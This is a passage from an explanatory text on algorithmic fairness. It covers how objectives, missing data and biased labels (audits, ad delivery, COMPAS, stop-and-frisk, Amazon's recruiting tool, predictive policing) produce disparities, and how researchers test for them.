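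Meanwhile, the more expensive audits have become harder to carry out. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS lost about 27 percent of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Its division for small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March to September 2025. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, new audits of individuals fell by 30 percent overall and by 27 percent for those with incomes above $400,000.

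### Omitted payoffs

None of the models in the table accounts for the burden of an audit on someone who has paid in full. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues call the general problem omitted-payoff bias. Suppose the value of a decision is u(Y) + v(Z), where Y is the outcome the model predicts and Z is everything else the decision-maker cares about. A person who weighs both may do worse on Y than a model that ignores Z, so comparing them on Y alone can make the model look better even when its decisions are worse overall.

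Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Their simulations suggested that a model could reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, which they define to include missed court dates. The judges may also have been trying to prevent violent crime or to avoid jailing more people from minority groups, so the researchers checked both goals and found that a model could reduce violent crime and racial disparities as well. This is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on having ignored those goals, but the researchers could not test goals they couldn't measure, such as releasing a defendant because a child had nobody else at home.

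For tax audits, we can roughly estimate the dollar value of one payoff the objective omits, which is sparing compliant people an audit. After the cost of the audits, regression brings in $6.75 billion a year more than the random forest classifier but leads to about 220,000 more fruitless audits. The IRS would prefer the classifier only if it thought sparing one compliant person an audit was worth at least about $30,000. That seems far too much for an audit conducted by mail, though perhaps less unreasonable for a long investigation of a small business. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If the IRS audited only people who might owe large sums, others might conclude that small amounts of cheating are safe.

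### Job ads that reach different people

The same problem appears in advertising, where outsiders can't retrain the system. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, placed an ad for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted it at both men and women. Over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely to click, so lack of interest doesn't explain the difference. The more likely cause is that advertisers compete to reach young women, which makes them more expensive to reach. A system that gets an advertiser the most views for its money will therefore show the ad to more men, even if its price data are complete and accurate.

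Predicted interest can have a similar effect. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran a variety of job ads on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. In the most extreme cases, lumber-industry ads reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85 percent female, and taxi-company ads one that was 75 percent Black. In another test, they made stereotypically male or female pictures so transparent that people could not see them but software could. Facebook still delivered the ads unevenly, so the platform's predictions must have played a part.

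Facebook's click predictions combine both kinds of fault. Facebook learns them from past clicks, which reflect existing stereotypes, and makes likely clicks part of the goal. Showing different jobs to different people could also be reasonable if their qualifications differ, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) compared ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. Domino's had more male drivers and Instacart had more female drivers, and Facebook's ad delivery was skewed in the same direction. The study found no such skew on LinkedIn.

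Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case about housing ads with the US Justice Department in 2022. It then introduced a system that compares the people who have seen an ad with those who could have seen it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more alike. This keeps the original goal and adds a fairness constraint. An outside evaluation by Imana and colleagues in 2025 found that the system reduces the differences but raises the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reaches fewer people. The researchers also tested another way of meeting the settlement's aims, which reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's system.

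### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies often rank posts by engagement, the likelihood that a user will click, like, share or reply. The engagement records can be accurate, since the platform logs every click, but people also click on things they would rather not have seen.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared goals for the same users. For each participant, they collected the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen and the tweets that a newest-first feed would have shown. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

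The researchers then ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, which is good evidence that the engagement goal had contributed to it. But people also tended to want tweets from their own political side, so the new ranking might strengthen echo chambers. If a platform wants its users to encounter opposing views, it will have to add that to the objective.

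## Testing the data: who is missing and what is recorded wrongly

Changing the target or the objective shows how much of a disparity comes from the problem formulation, but it can't reveal gaps or mistakes in the records. The city whose inspectors missed half of the defects in district B already had the right target, so it could find its problem only by checking the inspectors' work.

The table lists four checks on the data, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

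| Check | How to do it | What a positive result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare each group's share of the records with its share of the people the model will score | A group has a much smaller share of the records |
| Error as the sample grows | Train on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error | The gap keeps closing, which points to too little data; if it levels off, the cause lies elsewhere |
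| Re-measurement | Measure a random sample from each group again, using a better method | The corrections are larger or more frequent in one group |
| Outside source | Compare the records with a source that does not depend on the same recording process | The records fall short of the outside source by more in one group |

### Counting who is in the records

A coverage check can reveal gaps only in the groups it counts. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two sets of photographs that researchers used to test face software. They classified the people in them by gender and by skin type, using dermatologists' six-point scale. Adience was 52 percent female, so a check by gender alone would have found nothing wrong, but only 14 percent of the people in it had darker skin. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the people, although its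 makers had tried to make it geographically diverse.

Such a test set can hide a serious fault. If a program misclassified a third of darker-skinned women and nobody else, its overall error rate on a group with IJB-A's demographic proportions would be only about 1.5 percent.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that labels a face as male or female. The MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page gives error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, depending on the company. For lighter-skinned men, no company's error rate was above 0.8 percent.

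This study measured the skew in public test sets and had no access to the companies' training data. It therefore can't prove that the training data left out darker-skinned women, although people often cite it as proof and the explanation is plausible. Later work suggests that the cause is more complicated. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) looked for the reason behind the gap, and *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that this line of research found skin type itself has a minimal effect. If so, some other difference between the groups' faces or photographs must matter more. Training on equal numbers of each group doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center study in which every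 model identified one gender better than the other, even though Pew had trained them all on as many women as men.

The 2018 error rates are out of date. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. By August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial analysis in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender classifier.

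Gaps were smaller in a simpler task, finding a face in a degraded photograph. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reports an error measure of 8.5 percent for people with lighter skin and 9.7 percent for people with darker skin. Because the tasks differ, these figures don't show how the 2018 gaps have changed, and they are too old to describe software on sale in 2026. To know today's gap, a buyer has to test the current version on people like those it will be used on.

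### Watching the error as the sample grows

If a group has few records, the developers need to know whether more would help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use learning curves to find out. They train a model on samples of increasing size, test each version on held-back cases and plot the error for each group. They find that the curves usually fit the formula

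error in group *a* = α*ₐ* *nₐ*^(−β*ₐ*) + δ*ₐ*,

where *nₐ* is the number of training cases from the group, α*ₐ* and β*ₐ* determine how quickly the error falls, and δ*ₐ* is the floor it approaches. Suppose the error in group B is 0.10 + 2/√*n*. It is 30 percent with 100 cases, 20 percent with 400 and 12 percent with 10,000. If group A's floor is also 10 percent, enough data will close the gap. If A's floor is 4 percent, B will always be at least 6 points worse off than A could be.

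Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 Americans, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The model missed 39 percent of high-earning men and 45 percent of high-earning women. This gap shrank by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and would be about 4 points with unlimited data, according to the fitted curves. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11 percent of lower-earning men and 3 percent of lower-earning women, a gap of about 8 points that the curves project would not change with more data. More records of the same kind would therefore slightly narrow the gap in missed high earners but hardly affect the gap in false predictions of high income.

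To explain what remains, Chen and colleagues split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. "Bias" has its statistical meaning here. Take all the cases with the same features, and let *y*∗ be the best prediction anyone could make from those features. Let ŷ be the prediction of a model trained on one particular sample, and ȳ the average prediction over many such samples. With squared error, the parts are:

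- noise, the average of (Y − *y*∗)²
- bias, (*y*∗ − ȳ)²
- variance, the average of (ŷ − ȳ)².

Suppose some buildings in district B have identical files, but half of them have four defects and half have none. The best prediction is 2. If half of the possible training samples lead the model to predict 1 and the other half lead it to 2, its average prediction is 1.5. The noise is then 4, the bias 0.25 and the variance 0.25, which add up to an average squared error of 4.5. Inspecting many more buildings would remove the variance, but most of the error would remain until the city recorded something that distinguishes the bad buildings from the good ones, such as the age of the wiring.

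| Part that is larger in one group | Usual reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few cases, or very varied ones, for a flexible model | Collect more cases from that group |
| Bias | The formula is too simple to fit both groups | Use a more flexible model |
| Noise | The features predict the outcome less well in that group | Measure additional features |

The gap in error rate between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, and these differences can cancel. Two groups can therefore have the same error rate even though one needs more cases and the other needs better features. When the groups differ only in noise, a model using the existing features can make their error rates equal only by predicting worse than it could for at least one group.

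Noise is hard to measure directly. For men in the census data, one method gave an estimate of 10 to 19 percent and another gave 4 percent or less, so at least one estimate was wrong. Looking for subgroups with unusually large gaps is more practical. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women but only 16 percent of high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54 percent of high-earning women and 46 percent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that a more detailed list of management jobs might help.

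They also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from doctors' and nurses' notes. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, although they made up only 3.4 percent of the data and White patients made up 71 percent. A hospital that checked only coverage would have looked for more Hispanic patients. Error rates differed widely between ethnic groups for particular illnesses, ranging from 12 to 30 percent among cancer patients, so the hospital would do better to start with those illnesses. In a third test, on book reviews, the curves suggested that adding reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

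Chen and colleagues measure all of these errors against the recorded label and leave historical bias in labels outside the scope of their method. If inspectors reliably overlook half of the defects in B, the learning curve for B can still fall smoothly and level off at a low error.

### Measuring a random sample again

To find errors in the labels, the city could send its most careful inspectors to 100 randomly chosen buildings in each district without showing them the old reports. If they find an average of two defects per building in both districts, but the old reports list an average of two in A and one in B, the records have label measurement bias. The sample has to be random, like the IRS's research audits, because rechecking only buildings already flagged would not show whether the records for the others are accurate.

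A sample of 100 buildings is enough for the city to estimate the share of wrong records in a district to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 is enough to get within about 5.

A second opinion is useful only if it is likely to correct the first. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labels that people assign as measurements with several sources of error. They write the label that person *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

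Y*ᵢⱼₜ* = μ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*.

Here μ*ⱼ* is the true label, and β*ⱼ* is error caused by the item, for example because an image is blurred or a sentence is ambiguous. The term ρ*ᵢ* is error from the person's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of expertise, and σ*ᵢⱼₜ* is error from passing circumstances, such as tiredness.

Repeated measurements can separate some of these errors. If the same inspector reports three defects in a building on Monday and one on Thursday, the difference comes from circumstances. If one inspector consistently finds fewer defects than colleagues do in the same buildings, the cause is probably that inspector. This becomes a bias against B if the city always sends that inspector there. But if the cellars in B are locked, every ordinary inspector will miss the same defects, and their reports will agree despite being incomplete. To find those defects, the city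 needs to send an inspector who has a key to the cellars.

Chew and colleagues found evidence for all three kinds of error in a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. They also allow for tasks with no single true label. Two people may disagree about whether a post is hateful without either being mistaken, because they understand hatefulness differently. The framework includes a way to assess whether a task looks more like it has a shared truth or individual truths. If the truths are individual, better measurement won't settle whose judgement the model should predict. The developers have to decide that as part of the problem formulation.

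### Checking arrests against offences

Measuring arrests again can't produce a record of offences, yet courts use software that predicts rearrest to judge who is likely to reoffend.

Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend. Police detect 50 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 80 percent in group B. The recorded rates are then 0.20 × 0.50 = 10 percent and 0.20 × 0.80 = 16 percent. Group B looks 60 percent more likely to reoffend, and a larger sample with the same detection rates would not correct the error.

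A score can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and still correspond to different risks of reoffending in the two groups. If detection depends only on group, a person with a 20 percent chance of rearrest has a 40 percent chance of reoffending in group A and a 25 percent chance in group B. A court that detained everyone above some score would detain people in B who were less likely to reoffend than people it released in A.

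Dividing arrests by detection rates would correct this, but arrest records don't contain those rates, so they have to be estimated from sources outside the police, such as surveys that ask people about their own behaviour. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, they note that the limited evidence does not suggest that unequal enforcement plays a major part in arrests. Applying the same correction to all offences would therefore be wrong. People may also not admit to crimes in surveys, and the comparison is misleading if one group is more reluctant than the other.

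### How many hidden offences would change the answer?

When nobody knows the detection rates, an investigator can still ask how wrong the records would have to be to overturn a finding. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose that a tool gives 150 of the 1,000 people in group A a high score:

| Group A | Not rearrested | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 800 | 50 |
| High score | 100 | 50 |

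Another 100 people reoffended without being caught, so they are counted in the "not rearrested" column. The tool's true error rates depend on how many of them got high scores. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but got a high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who got a low one.

| Assumption about the 100 hidden reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | High scorers who reoffended |
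|---|---|---|---|
| There are none (the arrest records are complete) | 11.1% | 50% | 33% |
| All had low scores | 12.5% | 75% | 33% |
| All had high scores | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Half had high scores, like those who were rearrested | 6.3% | 50% | 67% |

If the false negative rate in group B were exactly 50 percent, the arrest records would show equal treatment. The true rate in group A could still be 25 points higher or lower.

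Fogliato and colleagues applied this reasoning to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones in a Florida county. Critics replied that COMPAS was calibrated, and that unequal error rates are unavoidable when one group is rearrested more often. Some people concluded that the disparity would disappear if both groups reoffended equally often.

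To test that idea, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that the records were complete for black defendants and that nobody was falsely arrested. They also assumed that 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Under most assumptions about who those people were, the disparities in error rates grew. The gap in false negatives would shrink only if COMPAS were better at identifying the reoffenders whom police missed than those they caught, which seems unlikely.

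The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is sensitive to hidden reoffenders, people who reoffended but were not recorded as doing so. It could fail if 4 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, depending on their scores. At 7 percent, it would fail whatever their scores were. With another statistical test, only 20 hidden reoffenders were enough if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. The 7 percent result is the most informative because it doesn't depend on which scores the hidden reoffenders had, while the figure of 20 describes only a worst case.

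Hidden offences can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues used sentencing records from Pennsylvania to build a tool that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. The whole discrepancy could be explained if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders, and no black reoffenders, had escaped arrest. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to correct the tool might introduce a bias. This example assumes for simplicity that all black reoffenders are caught, but the method also works when both groups have hidden offences.

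Fawkes and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into a general tool that covers proxy labels and selection. The investigator first draws a diagram of what might have influenced the recorded outcome, then sets a limit on the error. For a proxy label, the limit applies to the probability that the label differs from the true outcome. For selection, it applies to the share of people missing from the data. The software then finds the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit the data and the assumptions. As the investigator raises the limit, this range widens until it is no longer useful.

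Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on census income data to satisfy equalized odds (equal false positive and false negative rates across groups). With up to 5 percent of labels wrong and 5 percent of people missing, the disparity could have been as large as the measure allows. Across 14 datasets, measures based on predictive parity, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in each group, were the most sensitive to such errors. Demographic parity was the least sensitive, but that is a weak reason to prefer it, because it compares only selection rates and doesn't use the outcomes that might be wrong.

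Extra assumptions narrow the range, sometimes greatly. If police are equally likely to catch every reoffender in group A, whatever their features, those they catch are a fair sample of the group's reoffenders. Under that assumption, only the last row of the table above is possible, and the false negative rate is exactly 50 percent. But if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the assumption is false and the 50 percent figure is wrong. Fawkes and colleagues recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first, so that everyone can see which later assumption produces the result.

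### When the outcomes are missing

A similar calculation applies to selective labels. Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them default. The default rate among all applicants would be 6 percent if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 46 percent if they all would have defaulted. The range is 40 points wide because the bank refused 40 percent of applicants, and ten times as many applications would not narrow it at the same refusal rate.

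It may still be possible to judge whether the bank could use a fairer rule, because comparing two rules is easier than measuring one. If both rules would refuse an applicant, that applicant's unknown outcome affects their accuracy equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to study the "fairness-accuracy frontier". A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves accuracy for either group, or fairness, without doing worse on another of these three measures.

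For their strongest result, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates, and they assume nothing about how the bank chose its borrowers. They give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current rule on the frontier. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The bank could then no longer defend its rule by saying that nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

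Liu and colleagues get more precise answers by assuming that applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often whether or not the bank had lent to them. This would be false if loan officers noticed something that isn't in the file, just as landlords who turned inspectors away distorted the city's averages. As of October 2026, the work is still theoretical, and software and real applications are in preparation.

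### Biased data or biased programmers?

Developers' own prejudices might also affect the choices they make when they build a model, and so the result. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in *Biased Programmers?* (2020), a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly 80 percent were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer predicted the mathematics scores of 20,000 people from biographical details like those on a job application. The scores came from an international OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's actual score.

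They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative training data, and the other three received data with a realistic selection problem. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe this data in their trial registration as a sample biased against women. Of these three, one group got no further help, one got a reminder that the data might be biased, and one got the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for selection. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy and had the models score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

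Cowgill and colleagues attributed the bias in 8.2 million predictions mainly to the data. Engineers with representative data produced less biased predictions. About a third of that benefit came from their working longer and responding more to the rewards, apparently because better data made the effort seem more worthwhile. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. However, engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

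The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance, not bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it and ended up with worse models than engineers who received only the reminder.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the training data caused much of the bias in these models. How much of the bias it caused depends on the sample the researchers supplied. If the selection problem had been milder, better data would presumably have reduced the bias less. The finding about minority engineers is weak, since only about 5 percent of the participants were Black or Latino.

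The experiment can't compare biased data with a badly chosen target, because every engineer had to predict the same test score. Engineers with different backgrounds might choose different targets, even if they write equally biased code when the target is chosen for them.

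## How the same biased records can help or harm a group

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that the same records from prejudiced officials can make a model either harsher or more lenient towards the group those officials treat unfairly. The direction depends on the label the model is trained to predict.

### Searching one group on weaker suspicion

Their main example is police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. An officer knows some things that will go into the file, such as the person's age and the time and place (x), and some that won't, such as how the person is behaving (u). From these, the officer estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband, and searches if the chance is high enough. Biased officers accept weaker suspicion for one group. Let Y be 1 for someone carrying contraband, and let R be 1 for members of the group that officers are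 biased against and 0 for everyone else. Officers search (S = 1) when

E[Y | x, u, R] ≥ c − τR.

The threshold is c for group 0 and c − τ for group 1, so τ measures the officers' bias. The file has selective labels because nobody learns what the people who walked on were carrying.

Suppose each group divides into equal thirds, whose members have a 40, 20 and 5 percent chance of carrying contraband. Officers can tell which third a person is in, but the file records only the person's group. Officers search people in group 0 if the chance is above 30 percent, and people in group 1 if it is above 10 percent. They search a third of group 0 and find contraband on 40 percent of the people searched. They search two-thirds of group 1 and find it on 30 percent, the average of 40 and 20.

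A developer could train a model on these records in three ways:

| What the model predicts | Who is in the training data | Score for group 0 | Score for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband (Y) | People searched | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A search (S) | Everyone | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A search that finds contraband (Y × S) | Everyone | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| True chance of carrying contraband | | 0.217 | 0.217 |

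If officers then searched the people with the highest scores, the first model would direct searches toward group 0 and the other two would direct them toward group 1. All three would be wrong, because people in the two groups are equally likely to carry contraband.

Rambachan and Roth call the first result "bias reversal" and say that the other two models inherit the officers' bias. They prove three theorems about what happens to group 1 as τ grows, comparing people with the same recorded features:

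1. E[Y | x, R = 1, S = 1] falls or stays the same. More biased officers also search less suspicious people, which lowers the average among those searched.
2. E[S | x, R = 1] rises or stays the same, because officers search more people.
3. E[Y × S | x, R = 1] rises or stays the same, because extra searches can add discoveries but can't remove any.

Group 0's scores don't change. In the example, unbiased officers would use the 30 percent threshold for everyone, and both groups would have the scores in the group 0 column. If officers were so biased that they searched everyone in group 1, that group's scores would be 0.217, 1 and 0.217. The first score would be exactly right, because searching everyone removes the selection.

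Bias reversal doesn't make the first model fair. Officers search only the very suspicious-looking members of group 0, so the model exaggerates that group's risk, and it favours group 1 only for that reason. The theorem also compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so a model can show bias reversal and still search group 1 too often for some other reason. But as Rambachan and Roth point out, a model trained on unbiased officers' records would then search group 1 at least as often.

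The third label has a counterpart in medicine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies records in which patients who never had a diagnostic test count as healthy. A high score usually brings a patient more care, so this label harms whichever group doctors test less by lowering its scores.

### When prejudice means fewer records

Biased police create extra records about the group they target, while a biased employer creates fewer records about the group it disfavours. The theorem applies to both. Suppose the three kinds of people are now job applicants with a 40, 20 or 5 percent chance of doing well. A manager hires applicants from group 0 if their chance is above 10 percent, but hires applicants from group 1 only if it is above 30 percent. Among those hired, 30 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1 do well. A model that predicts performance from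 these records will favour group 1, while a model that predicts who gets hired will favour group 0.

Conversely, if a manager lowers the hiring standard for a group to help it, a model trained on the performance of the people hired may rate that group's applicants too low.

### A simulation with New York's searches

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people. For each search, the records include the person's age, gender and build, the time and place, whether the officer found contraband, and the officer's stated reason for the stop. The researchers let their simulated officers use the stated reason but hid it from the final models.

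First, they used part of the data to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband from everything in the records, including the stated reason. In the rest of the data, they treated every search for which this chance fell below a threshold as if it had never happened. They set different thresholds for Black and white people so that half of the searches always remained and Black people made up between 80 and 95 percent of those searched. They then trained models on the three labels and counted how many Black people each model placed in the riskier half.

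As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted contraband among the searched placed fewer Black people in that half, and the other two placed more. The effect therefore still appears with real features and a limited sample. But the researchers programmed the simulated officers to follow the threshold rule exactly, so the simulation can't show whether real officers' prejudice works this way.

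### What bias reversal depends on

The reversal occurs only if officers act on information that the records lack. If the records included everything officers noticed, the model could compare people who looked equally suspicious. It would estimate a 40 percent chance of carrying contraband for the most suspicious people in both groups, and the reversal would disappear.

The evidence also has to be accurate. Rambachan and Roth assume that it is, but note that officers might fabricate evidence against Black people or ignore evidence against white people. In the example, a small amount of either would cancel the reversal. If officers planted contraband on one in seven of the innocent people they searched in group 1, the recorded rate would rise from 30 to 40 percent, the same as in group 0. If they overlooked a quarter of what they found on group 0, that group's rate would fall from 40 to 30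 percent. With any more of either, the model would be harsher on group 1. This is a serious worry in hiring, where the manager who sets a higher bar for some applicants may later rate their work.

The result also depends on the bias taking the form of a different threshold. Rambachan and Roth show that it still holds if officers make random errors of a fairly general kind, but they warn that it may not hold if officers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately. For example, suppose a manager hires the best third of applicants from group 0 but can't tell good applicants from bad ones in group 1, and so hires a third of that group at random. Of those hired, 40 percent from group 0 do well, compared with 21.7 percent from group 1. A model that predicts performance will therefore favour group 0, although the two groups of applicants are equally good.

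Finally, the model needs data that records or reveals people's group. If the file in the search example did not record the group, and the groups were the same size, everyone would get a score of 0.33. If other features reveal the group perfectly, removing it changes nothing. If they reveal it only partly, the biased records can help or harm a group. Suppose the file records only neighbourhoods, and most of group 0 lives in the north and most of group 1 in the south. If the extra people searched by biased officers are the few members of group 1 who live in the north, their low rate of contraband will reduce the north's score, which mainly benefits group 0.

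### What Amazon's recruiting tool learned

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is probably the most famous example of a model that learned from past hiring. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

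Dastin doesn't say what the models predicted, and the explanation for the penalty depends on this. If the label was whether Amazon had hired or interviewed someone, the tool may have learned the recruiters' bias, as the second theorem would suggest. If the label was how well employees performed, a higher hiring bar for women should have favoured women, so the penalty would need another cause, such as biased ratings. If the tool instead favoured résumés that resembled earlier ones, the shortage of women among past applicants could have been enough to produce the penalty. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* argues that missing features are another possible cause.

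The label could have been something other than performance. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) say in *Hiring as Exploration* that screening software commonly predicts recruiters' interview decisions, or predicts hiring while counting everyone who never got an interview as a failure. These are the second and third labels in the search example.

Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* shows how this can happen. The researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored on a scale from 4 to 20. They added an average of 2.5 points to men's scores, subtracted as much from women's, and trained a model on the altered scores. The model's inputs were lists of numbers that a language model had produced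 from the application documents. Although the researchers left out explicit information about gender, almost no women remained in the model's top fifth. Another model could use the same lists to tell men's applications from women's with an AUC of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, the experiment shows how completely a model can inherit bias, but not how biased real admissions are.

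Amazon's tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### When the model's choices become its data

In these examples, a model learns from decisions people made. Once officers follow the model, its objective also affects which records it learns from next.

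Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a crime-prediction algorithm published by the software company PredPol to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. If police had followed the algorithm every day in 2011, they would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

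Lum and Isaac then supposed that police discover 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most crime happened in the places it was already targeting. Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. Lum is right, but the strength of the feedback depends on the assumed 20 percent increase.

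Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the process with an urn of coloured balls. Each day, a police officer draws a ball and puts it back. A red ball means patrolling area A, and a black one means area B. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. With n_A red balls, n_B black ones, and chances λ_A and λ_B of discovering a crime on a visit, the probability that the next added ball is red is

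n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

The formula should not include the numbers of balls, because they reflect where the police have already been. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each gets settles at a level that depends on the starting numbers of balls and on chance. If the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, almost all patrols eventually go to B, although A should get about 48 percent of them.

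In a simplified version, police start with equal patrols in A and B, then divide each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. The first month produces 10 discoveries in A for every 11 in B, so A gets slightly fewer patrols in the second month, and its share of discoveries falls further. A gets 28 percent of patrols after 10 months, 13 percent after 20, and less than 1 percent after 50. A's share of patrols shrinks even though every recorded crime is real and the police are equally good at finding crime in both areas.

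This is the third label from the search example. Police discover crimes only where they are looking, so the number discovered in an area grows with the number of patrols. Discoveries *per patrol* would stay at 10 and 11 percent no matter how the police divided their time.

Ensign and colleagues' correction uses the same idea. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the software discards 90 percent of the crimes police discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. With 1,000 patrols and a 10 percent crime rate in both areas, police discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the software keeps 9 from each. In simulations, this brought the predictions to roughly the correct shares in both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm.

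Crimes that residents report also limit the feedback, since they don't depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues compared the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, where the correct split would send 56.7 percent of patrols to the first. When the urn model used only discovered crimes, it eventually sent all patrols to that area. If reported crimes count as much as discovered ones, their formula gives about 60 percent.

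The 60 percent figure assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people reported a smaller share of crimes. Correcting for patrols would not help there, because the missing reports don't depend on where the police went.

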